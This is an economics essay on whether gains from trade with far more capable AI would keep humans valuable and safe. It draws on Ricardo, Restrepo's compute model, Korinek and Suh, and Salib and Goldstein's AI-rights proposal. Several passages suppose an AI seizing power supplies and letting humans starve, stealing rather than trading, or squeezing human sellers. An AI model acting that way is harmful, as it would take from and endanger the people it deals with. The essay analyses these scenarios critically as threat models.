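# Would gains from trade with far more capable AI preserve human bargaining power?

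## The claim that trade would keep humans valuable

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. David Ricardo formalised it in 1817, and economists still use it to explain why countries with very different productivity trade with each other. Some economists, legal scholars and technology writers now apply it to artificial intelligence, arguing that people could still have work worth paying for if AI systems outperformed them at every task. Some of them also argue that an AI that gains from dealing with people would have a reason not to harm them.

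Introducing a 2026 episode of the podcast *The Context Window*, the Harvard economist David Deming called it simply wrong to think that work will disappear once machines are better than people at "literally everything". Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, give the fullest statement of the argument about safety in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They want the law to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, so that humans and AI systems both have more to gain from commerce than from conflict.

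No AI system is yet better than people at everything, so AI "far more capable" than humans is still only a possible future. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's newest public model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. The research group Epoch AI has tested leading models on its own staff's work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

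### Why the better producer still hires

Salib and Goldstein explain comparative advantage with an example of two professionals. Alice is a tax attorney who bills $1,000 an hour. Betty is a tax accountant who can prepare Alice's tax return in an hour and charges $300. Alice could do the return herself in half an hour, so she has an absolute advantage, meaning she does the job more efficiently. But she would lose $500 in billing. That $500 is her opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative she gives up. Betty gives up less by spending an hour on the return, so she has the comparative advantage, meaning the lower opportunity cost. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower.

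For the example to apply to AI, an AI system must lack enough of some resource, as Alice lacks time. An AI system can copy itself and work on many things at once, so its time is not scarce, but computer chips might be. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024, the economics writer Noah Smith bases his argument on a shortage of compute, the processing capacity that AI systems run on.

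Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. Any chip time it spends steering robots around a server room is time it can't spend finding primes. The AI therefore does better by hiring people to look after the racks and paying them with something that takes little chip time to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine. This holds however intelligent the AI is, but only if it is short of some resource that human workers don't use up, and that resource always has a valuable alternative use.

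### From useful to safe

In its strongest form the claim is a chain of four steps.

1. Trade can leave both sides better off even when one side is better at everything.
2. So AI systems, or the people who own them, would want to trade with the rest of humanity.
3. So humans would stay valuable, however capable AI became.
4. So humans would keep bargaining power and safety, because anyone who harmed them would lose what they supply.

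Few writers assert the whole chain without conditions, but each step has serious defenders. A common objection to the second step is that humans do not trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) answered that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing pests off crops and carrying glue to cracks that no hand can reach. Grace roughly estimates that a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 a day, which is less than a human sweeper would cost. People could not get most of this work by force, because they can only kill an ant colony and take its crumbs. The trade does not happen because humans cannot tell ants what they want or promise them payment, whereas humans and AI systems can talk to each other. Grace concedes that people may one day be less useful to AI than ants could be to people.

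The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is usually cited for the claim that being useful gives people power. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he wrote that where AI complements human work, people "remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power", in politics as well as in the labour market. Salib and Goldstein connect trade to safety, arguing that each contract makes both sides a little richer and the contracts can go on indefinitely, so a party that destroys its trading partner for a one-time gain gives up a long stream of future ones.

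Brynjolfsson's sentence supports the chain less than it seems to. It concerns AI that cannot produce without people, and Brynjolfsson warns in the same essay that workers lose economic and political bargaining power when machines replicate what they can do. Comparative advantage is meant to cover that second case, in which the machine could do everything itself. Betty is useful to Alice but not indispensable. If she refuses the job, Alice does her own taxes and ends up $200 worse off, so Betty has only $200 of leverage.

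### What a deal settles and what it leaves open

Betty's fee is an example of the terms of trade, the amount of imports a party gets for each unit of its exports. Comparative advantage does not fix the fee, because Alice gains at any price below $500 and Betty gains at any price above what she could earn elsewhere in the same hour. If Alice learned to finish the return in three minutes, doing it herself would cost her $50, so she would refuse to pay Betty more than that. If Alice's billing rate also rose to $20,000 an hour, the limit would rise to $1,000. Betty's prospects therefore depend on whether Alice's speed at tax returns grows faster than the value of her other work.

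Where the price falls between the limits depends on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if there is no deal, and on bargaining power, which is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose by refusing them. CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, part of an online economics textbook, gives an example. A worker and an employer named Bunker can share 220 points if they cooperate. If they part ways, the worker gets 50 and Bunker gets 60, so cooperation creates a gain of 110 over their outside options. Bunker moves first and offers a split of 51 for the worker and 169 for Bunker. Both are better off if the worker accepts, but the worker gets only 1 point of the gain and Bunker gets 109.

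CORE Econ then raises the worker's outside option from 50 to 80 and changes nothing else. Bunker now has to offer 81 and keeps 139. The worker is no more productive than before, so the extra 30 points come entirely from the better outside option.

Conversely, if Bunker could cut the worker's outside option to 10, an offer of 11 would be enough. CORE Econ's *Property and power* counts threatening heavy losses as one of two main forms of economic power, along with setting the terms of an exchange through a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Building on this distinction, Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which for humans could be less than they had before AI existed. The stronger party could bring this about without a war, by outbidding people for land and energy. Both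 sides could then sign a peaceful and efficient agreement that left humans worse off than if they had never met the AI.

### Who is on the other side of the table

"Trade with AI" can mean two different situations. In one, which is the situation today, people trade with the owners of AI under human law. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, and that an AI cannot make an enforceable contract, keep what it earns or stop its owner from deleting it. Anyone who sells labour in such an economy is bargaining with a firm or a person, and can turn to courts, unions and elections for help. Smith assumes this arrangement, in which all the profits of AI flow to humans, and lists its possible end among the things worth worrying about. The arrangement does not guarantee a good outcome for most people. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the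 other party is whoever controls it, so much depends on how far those people care about everyone else.

In the other situation, AI systems hold property and bargain for themselves. Salib and Goldstein recommend bringing this about deliberately by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed. They argue that an AI can be deterred only if it has something to lose, such as wealth and ongoing contracts. Humans would then depend on courts being able to bind a party far more capable than the judges. Salib and Goldstein expect ordinary legal process to handle small exchanges, such as a vaccine for some computing time, but they accept that it could not enforce a mutual promise not to destroy each other, since a breach would leave nobody to sue.

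### Five questions for the evidence

The step from "trade benefits both sides" to "the weaker side keeps power and security" bundles together several questions that can have different answers.

1. *Do gains from trade exist?* Comparative advantage leaves out the cost of dealing with the other party. People do not employ chimpanzees, as *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* observes, because training and communicating with them would cost more than their work is worth. The essay regards this as a low bar for humans to clear. But the bar exists, and an AI that found people slow, unreliable or hard to supervise might decide that the saving was not worth the trouble.

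2. *Who gets them?* Writers who accept the principle and writers who distrust it agree that it leaves this open. An Econlib article of May 2026, which defends the value of human work with the case of a master weaver who leaves the bobbins to an apprentice, states that comparative advantage "says nothing about how the benefits are distributed". *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a more pessimistic essay from the same year, adds that it does not settle wages or the number of jobs either. Competition among sellers matters here as well. If Alice can choose among a hundred accountants, each of them has to undercut the others.

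3. *Are they enough to live on?* A worker can gain from a job that pays less than food and shelter cost, so long as the alternative is worse. Salib and Goldstein see the danger most clearly where energy is the scarce resource. People need energy to stay alive, so an AI short of it would do the work itself and would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. An AI short of chips would have no such reason, because people can live without chips. In Mohseni's terms, it is not enough that humans add something to what AI produces: what they add has to be worth more than the share of resources they need.

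4. *Who loses more if trade stops?* Two parties can depend on each other very unequally, a relationship that political scientists call asymmetric interdependence. Alice loses $200 if Betty walks away, or almost nothing if another accountant is free that afternoon. If Alice is Betty's only client, Betty loses her income. Both gain from the arrangement, yet only Alice can credibly threaten to end it.

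5. *Would taking pay better than trading?* The textbook comparison is between trading and being left alone. As a contribution to *Comparative advantage and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out, the theorem does not rule out that one party could do better still by killing the other and taking its goods. The economist Henry Thompson puts the choice in a simple form. An AI that wants zinc, Thompson (2025) supposes in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, can buy it from the humans who own it or steal it. Theft saves the purchase price, so the AI buys only if it expects a punishment that makes theft the worse deal. Skilled work is harder to steal than zinc, which is Grace's point about the ants, and so the answer may differ for what people own and what they do. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources would protect humans only until the resources had changed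 hands. After that, the AI would need a continuing use for human labour.

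## Who gains when one trading partner is vastly larger

Alice and Betty are one person each, but an AI economy could be larger than the human one as well as more skilled, because anyone with enough chips can run more copies of an AI system. In standard trade theory, a small economy that trades with a much larger one in a competitive market gets nearly all the gains.

### Why the large side's costs set the price

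*The Ricardian Model* (Deardorff, 2007) starts with two countries that make two goods using only labour. Each worker's output is fixed, and competition keeps prices equal to costs. Before trade, the price of one good in terms of the other therefore equals its opportunity cost in each country.

Once the countries trade, if each can make enough of its speciality for both, each makes only that good, the price settles between the two old prices, and both gain. But if one country is too small to meet the whole demand for its good, the larger one has to keep making some of that good too. The price then has to equal the larger country's own cost. If it were lower, producers there would stop making the good, and the small country could not supply everyone. If it were higher, nobody there would import it. So the small country trades at the large country's old price, and the large country, in Deardorff's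 words, "neither gains nor loses from trade". Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats AI as the large country.

Suppose that 100 humans face a million AI units. In a given period, each human can make 1 unit of maintenance or 0.1 units of research, and each AI unit can make 10 of maintenance or 100 of research. The AI is ten times better at maintenance and a thousand times better at research. But a human gives up only 0.1 units of research to make a unit of maintenance, while an AI unit gives up 10, so humans have the comparative advantage in maintenance.

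Suppose also that the AI side needs a million units of maintenance. Humans can supply at most 100, so AI units still do nearly all of it, giving up 10 research for each unit of maintenance. If many AI buyers compete for human workers, they will bid the price up to 10 research per unit. Humans who keep 50 units of maintenance for themselves and sell the other 50 then receive 500 research, compared with the 5 they could have produced with the same labour. The AI side gains nothing, because the five AI units freed from maintenance produce 500 research, the same amount it pays.

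Humans' small numbers would help them in trade with a much larger AI economy. In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, Samuelson (2004) called it a "counterintuitive truth" that if China had fewer people, each of them would gain more from trade with the United States, at American expense.

The price depends on whether the AI side wants more maintenance than humans can supply, not on the number of AI units. If it wanted only 40 units of maintenance, the hundred humans could supply them all with workers to spare. The best alternative for those spare workers is research, at 0.1 each, so they would undercut each other until the price of maintenance fell to 0.1. Humans would then gain nothing from trade, even with a million AI units on the other side.

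### What a refusal would cost the AI side

At a price of 10, the AI side has no reason to be content with the market. Cheng, Sachs and Yang, in *An Inframarginal Analysis of the Ricardian Model*, found that a country making both goods would want to impose a tariff, while its partner, which makes only one, would prefer free trade. An AI side that acted as a single buyer could go further and refuse to pay more than 0.11 units of research per unit of maintenance. Fifty units of maintenance would then earn humans 5.5 units of research, half a unit more than they could make alone, so they would still be better off accepting.

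The table shows how the price divides the gain when humans sell 50 units.

| Price of maintenance, in research | Humans receive | Humans gain | AI side gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 495 | 0 |
| 5 | 250 | 245 | 250 |
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 450 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 495 |

The total surplus is always 495. The AI side could produce 100 million if all its units did research, so the surplus is about one part in 200,000 of that.

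The last column also shows what the AI side would lose if humans refused to work. At a price of 10, it would lose nothing, while humans would lose 99% of the research they consume. At a price of 0.1, the AI side would lose 495 units of research, because it would have to move five of its million units to maintenance. Humans here can gain a lot from trade without having a credible threat to withhold their work, and the better the price they get, the less their refusal would hurt the AI side.

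Humans could try to bargain as a union. With equal bargaining power, the standard formula would split the surplus in half, at a price of 5.05. But equal power is a generous assumption, because humans have nearly all their research at stake and the AI has about one part in 400,000 of its own. Without a union, humans would do worse. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy the same input from several identical human groups, each group gets only its outside option, however much the AI depends on the input.

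### Prospering without a threat

Most sellers have no leverage of this kind. A wheat farmer who refused to sell would not change the price of bread. The farmer still gets the market price, because mills compete for grain and the law stops them from taking it. The hundred humans selling at a price of 10 are in the same position. If their property is safe and the buyers cannot collude, they can be rich without anyone needing them. The economist Robin Hanson has a similar hope. In Mohseni's summary, Hanson thinks a law that all parties accept matters most, and that under it humans could live on income from what they own.

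This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people without leverage must be poor, but it relies on competition and law, which trade does not supply. A million copies of one AI model might not compete as a million mills would. Even if they did, competition could raise the human share only as far as what humans add to the AI side's output, as Mohseni also shows, and in the example that is one part in 200,000.

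The AI side might also get more from the resources that humans use than from human work. In the forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, both gain. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy that the person used for one. The AI will trade if guarantees already protect the person's energy supply, but comparative advantage adds no security without those guarantees.

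Mohseni replies to Hanson that someone has to enforce the law after humans have lost their leverage. The enforcer would be either another AI, in which case the outcome would depend on how much that AI cares about humans, or a constraint built into the AI itself. Law could still work with either enforcer, but the humans' safety would come from the enforcer rather than from the value of their maintenance work.

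### How trade can leave the weaker side worse off than before

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's result assumes each side owns itself and is free to walk away. Even then, the result does not imply that trade will remain as beneficial as it was the year before.

In an article about American fears of outsourcing to China and India, Samuelson shows how a country can lose its earlier gains from trade. His example gives America 100 workers and China 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 of good 2, and a Chinese worker can make 0.05 of good 1 or 0.2 of good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good, and Samuelson measures real income as the square root of the product of the two amounts consumed. Without trade, real income per head is 0.5 in America and 0.05 in China. With trade, America makes only good 1, China makes only good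 2, and both incomes double.

If Chinese workers become four times as productive in good 2, which China already exports, America's imports get cheaper and its income per head doubles again, from 1.0 to 2.0. If they instead become sixteen times as productive in good 1, which America exports, the opportunity costs in the two countries become identical. Neither country then has a reason to trade, and American income per head falls from 1.0 to 0.5. American workers produce as much per hour as before, but they lose the whole gain from trade for as long as the technology lasts.

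An appendix gives a less extreme case, in which trade grows. China doubles its productivity in a third good that both countries had been making, and America stops making it. World output rises by 19%, but American income falls by 20.6%, though America still does better than it would without trade.

Like Betty, the hundred humans gain when the other side gets better at its own speciality and lose when it gets better at theirs. If AI became ten times better at research, which humans buy, the price of maintenance would rise to 100 units of research, and the humans' 50 units of maintenance would bring in 5,000. If AI became ten times better at maintenance instead, the price would fall to 1 and they would receive 50. If it became a hundred times better at maintenance, the price would be 0.1 and the humans would gain nothing from trade. Beyond that point, they would gain by selling research and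 buying maintenance.

People could also push down the price of their own work. Bhagwati (1958), in *Immiserizing Growth*, showed that a country can produce more and end up poorer because its extra output lowers the price of its exports, though the conditions are demanding. The danger is greatest where a country makes little of what it imports and can neither switch to making it nor easily do without it. Even then, either foreign demand must respond so weakly to lower prices that selling more brings in less, or growth must draw workers away from making the goods that the country also imports.

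Samuelson's second appendix gives a numerical example of weak demand. China's output of good 2 rises from 200 to 800, but its price falls to a sixteenth of what it was, so the total value of the output drops from 200 units of good 1 to 50. The hundred humans are safe from this as long as the price stays fixed at 10, because nothing they do can change it. But if they already supplied most of the maintenance that the AI side wanted, better tools would let each of them do more and could leave all of them earning less.

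In these cases the country still does at least as well as it would without trade. *N-S Trade with Weak Institutions* (Anderson, 2018) describes a case where it may do worse. A rich North trades with a poor South, and the goods pass through a Southern port where some people live by theft or extortion. Southern workers can choose between producing and stealing, so in equilibrium both earn the same income. When thieves take Northern goods and sell them locally, the theft acts like an import tax that the South keeps. Thieves also produce nothing, which keeps Southern exports scarce and their price high.

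Suppose the North now pays for guards. Some thieves go back to productive work, the South exports more, and the price of its exports falls. The guards are Northern workers who no longer produce anything, so Northern goods become scarcer and more expensive. The North gains and the South loses, even though crime falls. If the guards cost nothing, both sides would gain from them in this case.

The South can even end up worse off than with no trade. It would then do better to make everything at home, but the North's guards would not protect a producer who tried this alone, and a weak government may not be able to get everyone to switch together.

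Anderson illustrates the model with records of the British East India Company, which increasingly fortified its warehouses in India in the late seventeenth century. Between 1664 and 1698, India's terms of trade were on average more than 13% worse than in the base period. This fits the model, but the figures cannot separate the effect of the forts from the effects of other changes at the time.

This model is useful for understanding whom a strong buyer chooses to deal with. It is not a guide to whether a powerful AI would steal, because its thieves come from the weaker side. The North can pay a Southern ruler to stop the theft. A ruler who cares only about personal income will accept a smaller payment than a government that counts its people's losses, so the North prefers the selfish ruler and has a reason to protect that ruler from the government. An AI side that could choose its human counterparts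 might have the same preference.

### When dealing with humans costs more than it saves

The analysis so far has left out transaction costs, such as the time spent finding a worker, explaining the job and checking the result. In the worked example, a unit of human maintenance saves a tenth of one AI unit's time. If instructing and checking the worker takes more time than that, the AI side does better to do the job itself, even if the worker would do it for free.

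This makes absolute advantage matter again. If every AI unit became ten times faster at both tasks, the AI side would still give up 10 units of research for each unit of maintenance, so in theory the human wage would not change. But a unit of human maintenance would now save only a hundredth of an AI unit's time, so instructions that had been worth giving might no longer be. Much depends on whether the AI also gets faster at managing people. It can do other work while a person thinks or works, so human slowness matters only to the extent that it uses up compute.

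Transport costs do something similar in trade between countries. Deardorff explains that they create a band of goods that nobody trades, because the difference in cost is too small to pay for the shipping. When a country becomes more productive, some of the goods it used to import fall into this band. Lower wages can help an exporter overcome shipping costs, but no wage is low enough if supervision alone costs the buyer more than the work is worth. In a three-country version of the model, Cheng and colleagues found that a country with inefficient transactions may be left out of trade altogether. AI systems that dealt easily with each other might leave humans out in the same way.

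One remedy is to make each deal bigger. *Diagon* (2026), a testbed for labour markets among AI agents, charges agents for the computing they use to make each decision, regardless of the contract's value. A contract for a single task is worth too little to cover that charge, so each contract is for a batch of similar tasks. Similarly, hiring a person for a year of maintenance could be worthwhile even if hiring one for an hour is not.

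Humans can talk to AI, and Grace argues that a stronger party can trade with a weaker one without sharing most of its concepts. With ants, it would help just to be able to say "go over there and we won't kill you". AI may also make dealing with people easier. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics chapter on AI agents that search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf, predicts that these agents will cut transaction costs dramatically.

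AI agents can already hire people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a marketplace where an agent can search for workers, post a job, choose an applicant, inspect evidence of the work and release payment. The market is very small. A preprint from February 2026 counted 303 jobs on the site and traced 99 of them to channels that software uses. The survey found no general system for recruiting, paying and checking human workers across institutions. According to the survey, there may also be no point in delegating to an agent if a person has to confirm its every action. Some of the burden of dealing with humans therefore comes from human oversight, and people who reduce that oversight to stay competitive would give up some of their control.

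## What economic models say about wages after human-level AI

When a very large economy trades with a small one, the large economy's costs set the price. If AI is the large economy and can do every kind of work, human wages would equal the cost of having AI do the same work. Economists have built models to estimate those wages and workers' share of national income.

### A wage equal to the compute it saves

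In the model of the Yale economist Restrepo, people and compute can each do any kind of work. A person does one unit of work in a given time, and AI needs α units of compute to match it. The total for each kind of work is therefore:

work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ α)

The harder a job is for computers, the larger its α. Restrepo assumes that AI developers eventually find a way to do every job, so α is never infinite, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Under these assumptions, even a therapist's human touch makes α larger but not infinite. Patients might prefer a person to a machine of equal skill, but Restrepo doubts that they would still insist on a person if the machine could match a tireless team of the world's best experts.

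The model has two kinds of work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more expensive, for the economy to keep growing. Likely examples are farming, energy production, science and national defense. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, and might include crafts, hospitality and judging court cases.

Restrepo's main result is that compute ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, even though Ricardo's principle suggests that AI should specialise and leave the rest to people. Suppose that AI did all the science and people grew all the food. Compute keeps growing and the human workforce does not, so research would expand while harvests stayed the same. Food would become so valuable relative to research that some compute would be worth moving into farming. As in the maintenance example, the larger side ends up making both goods. Only supplementary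 work can be left entirely to people, because the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it.

Once compute does some of every bottleneck job, a worker's contribution is the compute that hiring them saves. If replacing a farm worker takes 50 units of compute, hiring one frees those units for other uses, and the wage equals what they can produce there. A worker who asked for more would lose the job to a machine. People in jobs that only humans do earn even less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise employers would automate those jobs too.

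This puts a limit on the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers:

labour share ≤ H ÷ (Q + H)

Q is the total supply of compute, and H is the compute needed to replace every worker. Restrepo calculates H by multiplying the number of people with each skill by the compute needed to match one of them, then adding up the results. H stays roughly constant while Q grows, so the limit falls towards zero.

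Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second, that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21, and that they might one day reach 10^54. If there are 10 billion people and replacing each one takes 10^16 calculations per second, H is 10^26.

| Total compute (calculations per second) | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 99.999% |
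| 10^26 | 50% |
| 10^28 | 1% |
| 10^54 | 1 part in 10^28 |

On these assumptions, compute would have to grow 100,000-fold before the limit reached one half. But the brain is only a rough guide to how much compute AI would need. If AI could do a person's job with a hundredth of the brain's calculations, 1,000-fold growth would be enough.

The same figures imply a limit on what people could achieve by refusing to work. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped, because production requires both machines and workers. In the model's long run, total output is the sum of what compute and people each produce, so if everyone stopped working, the economy would lose only what it had been paying them. At 10^28 calculations per second, that is at most 1% of output.

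### Higher pay with almost no weight in the economy

Workers need not be poor even if labour receives a tiny share of national income. If national income grew a thousandfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 1%, total wages would still be almost 17 times as high. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which fits a different model to economic data, also finds that wages rise, but more slowly than output, so the labour share falls.

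Restrepo goes further and argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went on producing as before, they would earn their old wages. If they earned less outside the zone, the economy could produce more by moving them there, and competitive markets would exploit that gain.

The argument covers workers as a group, so particular occupations can still lose. It also assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce resources. If production needs land or minerals, the AI-free zone has to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources. Even if it did not, the combined income from wages and land would still rise, though workers who own no land could still be worse off.

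In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares the future with an economy in which computers do no work, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from partial to full automation could lower wages. Thompson and colleagues point to evidence that pay has fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

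They also question two technical assumptions. The model assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling both compute and labour doubles output. Shortages of rare earth minerals or other materials could prevent that. The model also assumes that compute will keep growing, although annual improvements in chip performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, but if the supply of compute stopped growing, the limit on the labour share would stop falling.

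### How a wage collapse could happen

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) starts from an economy that has already automated about 61% of tasks. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so plentiful machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages therefore rise as long as investment in machines keeps up with automation. If automation gets too far ahead, there are too few machines to do all the automated tasks. People then have to do some of them, and their wage falls to what a machine earns.

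| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, with some always left over | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

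With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, the wage falls by almost two-thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. In the baseline AGI scenario, it then stays at 0.5 while the economy grows by 18% a year.

People in this model would also earn 0.5 if there were no machines, so Restrepo and the critics can both be right. Full automation does not push wages below what people would earn without machines, but today's workers earn far more than that because machines already make their work more valuable. The guarantee would still hold if they lost all of that extra pay.

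Korinek and Suh also describe ways to avoid or soften the collapse. If AI speeds up innovation, wages rise along with the returns to everything else. Societies could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything.

### A shortage that people do not share

Noah Smith is more hopeful. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he imagines that an AI doctor can use a certain amount of compute to provide an appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same compute could do $2,000 of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human doctor, who has no more valuable use for the hour.

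A common objection is that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for whatever AI does best, so diverting compute from those uses always means giving up something of value. Restrepo's model supports part of this reply. In the basic version, the price of compute settles above zero but does not keep rising as compute grows, so wages also level off above zero. In an extended version, AI also does scientific research, which improves technology and raises what each unit of compute can produce. By the same formula, wages then rise too, though the labour share still falls to zero.

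Smith's argument requires AI to be limited by the supply of chips, which people can do without, rather than by energy, which they need. Smith expects chips to remain the tighter limit because turning energy into compute is difficult and expensive, with the cost of a chip factory doubling about every four years. But when republishing the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that the real economic danger is AI taking too much land and energy, and called for laws to limit how much data centres can use. The hopeful case therefore depends partly on whether governments pass such laws.

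Salib and Goldstein, who make the same distinction, add that an AI short of chips could pay people in energy, which it would have little reason to hoard. People could also keep trading with each other, since AI services would be too expensive for many everyday jobs.

Suppose a person needs 100 units of energy to live for a day, and an AI could do that person's daily work with 5. If chips are scarce, the wage depends on what else those chips could do, and it might buy thousands of units of energy. If manufacturers can easily turn energy into more chips, and the 5 units include the energy needed to make them, no employer will pay more than the price of 5 units for a day's work. The person can still find work, but a day's pay covers at most a twentieth of the energy they need to live for a day.

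In practice, several of the resources AI uses would be scarce at once. Restrepo counts energy together with compute when AI does physical work, so even a model of scarce compute includes a resource people also need.

### Wages below the cost of living

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, has made the best-known case that wages could fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to live on. Tabarrok (2025) explains the reasoning in *What About The Horses?* but disputes the conclusion. Barnett treats AI systems as extra workers who are interchangeable with people. If the number of workers grows much faster than the stock of buildings, tools and other capital, each worker has less to work with and produces less.

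In the standard version of such a model, capital earns about a third of national income. A thousandfold increase in workers with no new capital would then cut the wage to a tenth of its previous level. Investors would respond to the high returns by building more capital, and if capital also grew a thousandfold, the wage would recover completely.

Land could keep wages from recovering fully. If the supply of land is fixed and a tenth of income goes to it, the wage would still be half its old level after both workers and capital had grown a thousandfold. Korinek and Suh find a similar effect when a tenth of income goes to a fixed resource such as minerals. Even in their business-as-usual scenario, where some tasks always remain for people, wages peak after about 10 years, and human labour is no longer scarce after 25 years.

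These results show that wages can fall a long way, but not that they would fall below the cost of living, which depends on how cheap AI makes food, housing and energy. Barnett also accepts that faster innovation could raise wages by more than the extra competition lowers them. The danger is greatest if AI can replace workers quickly but does little to increase the supply of necessities.

### Are horses a fair comparison?

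The horse population shrank after motor vehicles became available, even though horses must still have had a comparative advantage in something. According to Smith, the main problem was that horses needed city land for stables and people's time to look after them, and both had more profitable uses. Food was less of a problem because it was getting cheaper. Smith thinks the energy humans need could likewise have more profitable uses.

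Tabarrok thinks people are in a much better position than horses were. Engines outperformed horses by about the same margin at every task, so horses had little to gain from specialising. AI's lead over people varies widely between tasks, and people can move to the work where it is smallest. This difference does help people, but it protects them less than it seems to. In Restrepo's model, the compute needed to replace a person also varies between tasks, and people specialise in the work that saves the most compute. They earn more as a result, but their wages still stop growing when only the supply of compute grows.

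Horses could not drive tractors, but Tabarrok argues that people can use new technology and extra capital to produce more, which is why farmers still make a living although food has become very cheap. The past two centuries support this argument, but almost every new machine in that time needed a human operator. If AI can also operate the machines, new technology raises wages only if it increases the amount or value of the compute that a worker saves by doing the job instead of AI.

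Finally, unlike horses, people own things. Tabarrok expects the human owners of AI to spend much of their new wealth on things that people make, just as people who gained from search engines spent more on restaurants and health care. Tabarrok admits that this might not happen if most people came to want virtual-world status goods that only AI could make. Workers could also do badly if robots with human-like intelligence were cheap enough to replace them but added little to economic growth.

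The comparison with horses is a warning about what can happen when a worker's upkeep costs more than the work is worth. It is a poor forecast for people who keep their property and their right to vote.

### What the labour share shows so far

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year 2026 could be the only one since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own measure was 52.8% in the second quarter. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) notes that this was the lowest since the series began in 1947, and down from 63.9% in early 2000.

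These figures cannot show that AI is the cause. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, long before today's AI. The figures also do not show that workers are getting poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the United States would lower the labour share but raise average wages, though some workers could lose.

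Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, connects the decline with a marked worsening of labour's bargaining position. That may be right, but the share alone doesn't prove it. Almost all production still needs people, so a general strike today would reduce output by far more than the half of income that workers receive. The loss would equal workers' share only in an economy like Restrepo's, where compute could continue production without them.

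### Income and influence without work

People could be rich even with a labour share of zero if they owned the compute. Restrepo suggests taxing the gains to pay everyone an income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Smith thinks governments are unlikely to let AI's owners take everything while everyone else starves. But a state has to enforce taxes and property rights, and Thompson and colleagues warn that extreme wealth could give the shareholders of AI firms overwhelming political power.

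*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence governments by voting and protesting, and also because governments depend on them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that harms its people loses revenue, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could weaken this dependence by producing most of the taxable income and by running the bureaucracy and security forces. Elections might continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring the results.

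Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that could occur without an AI seizing power. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The first could lead to the second, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use their wealth to influence the laws meant to protect people.

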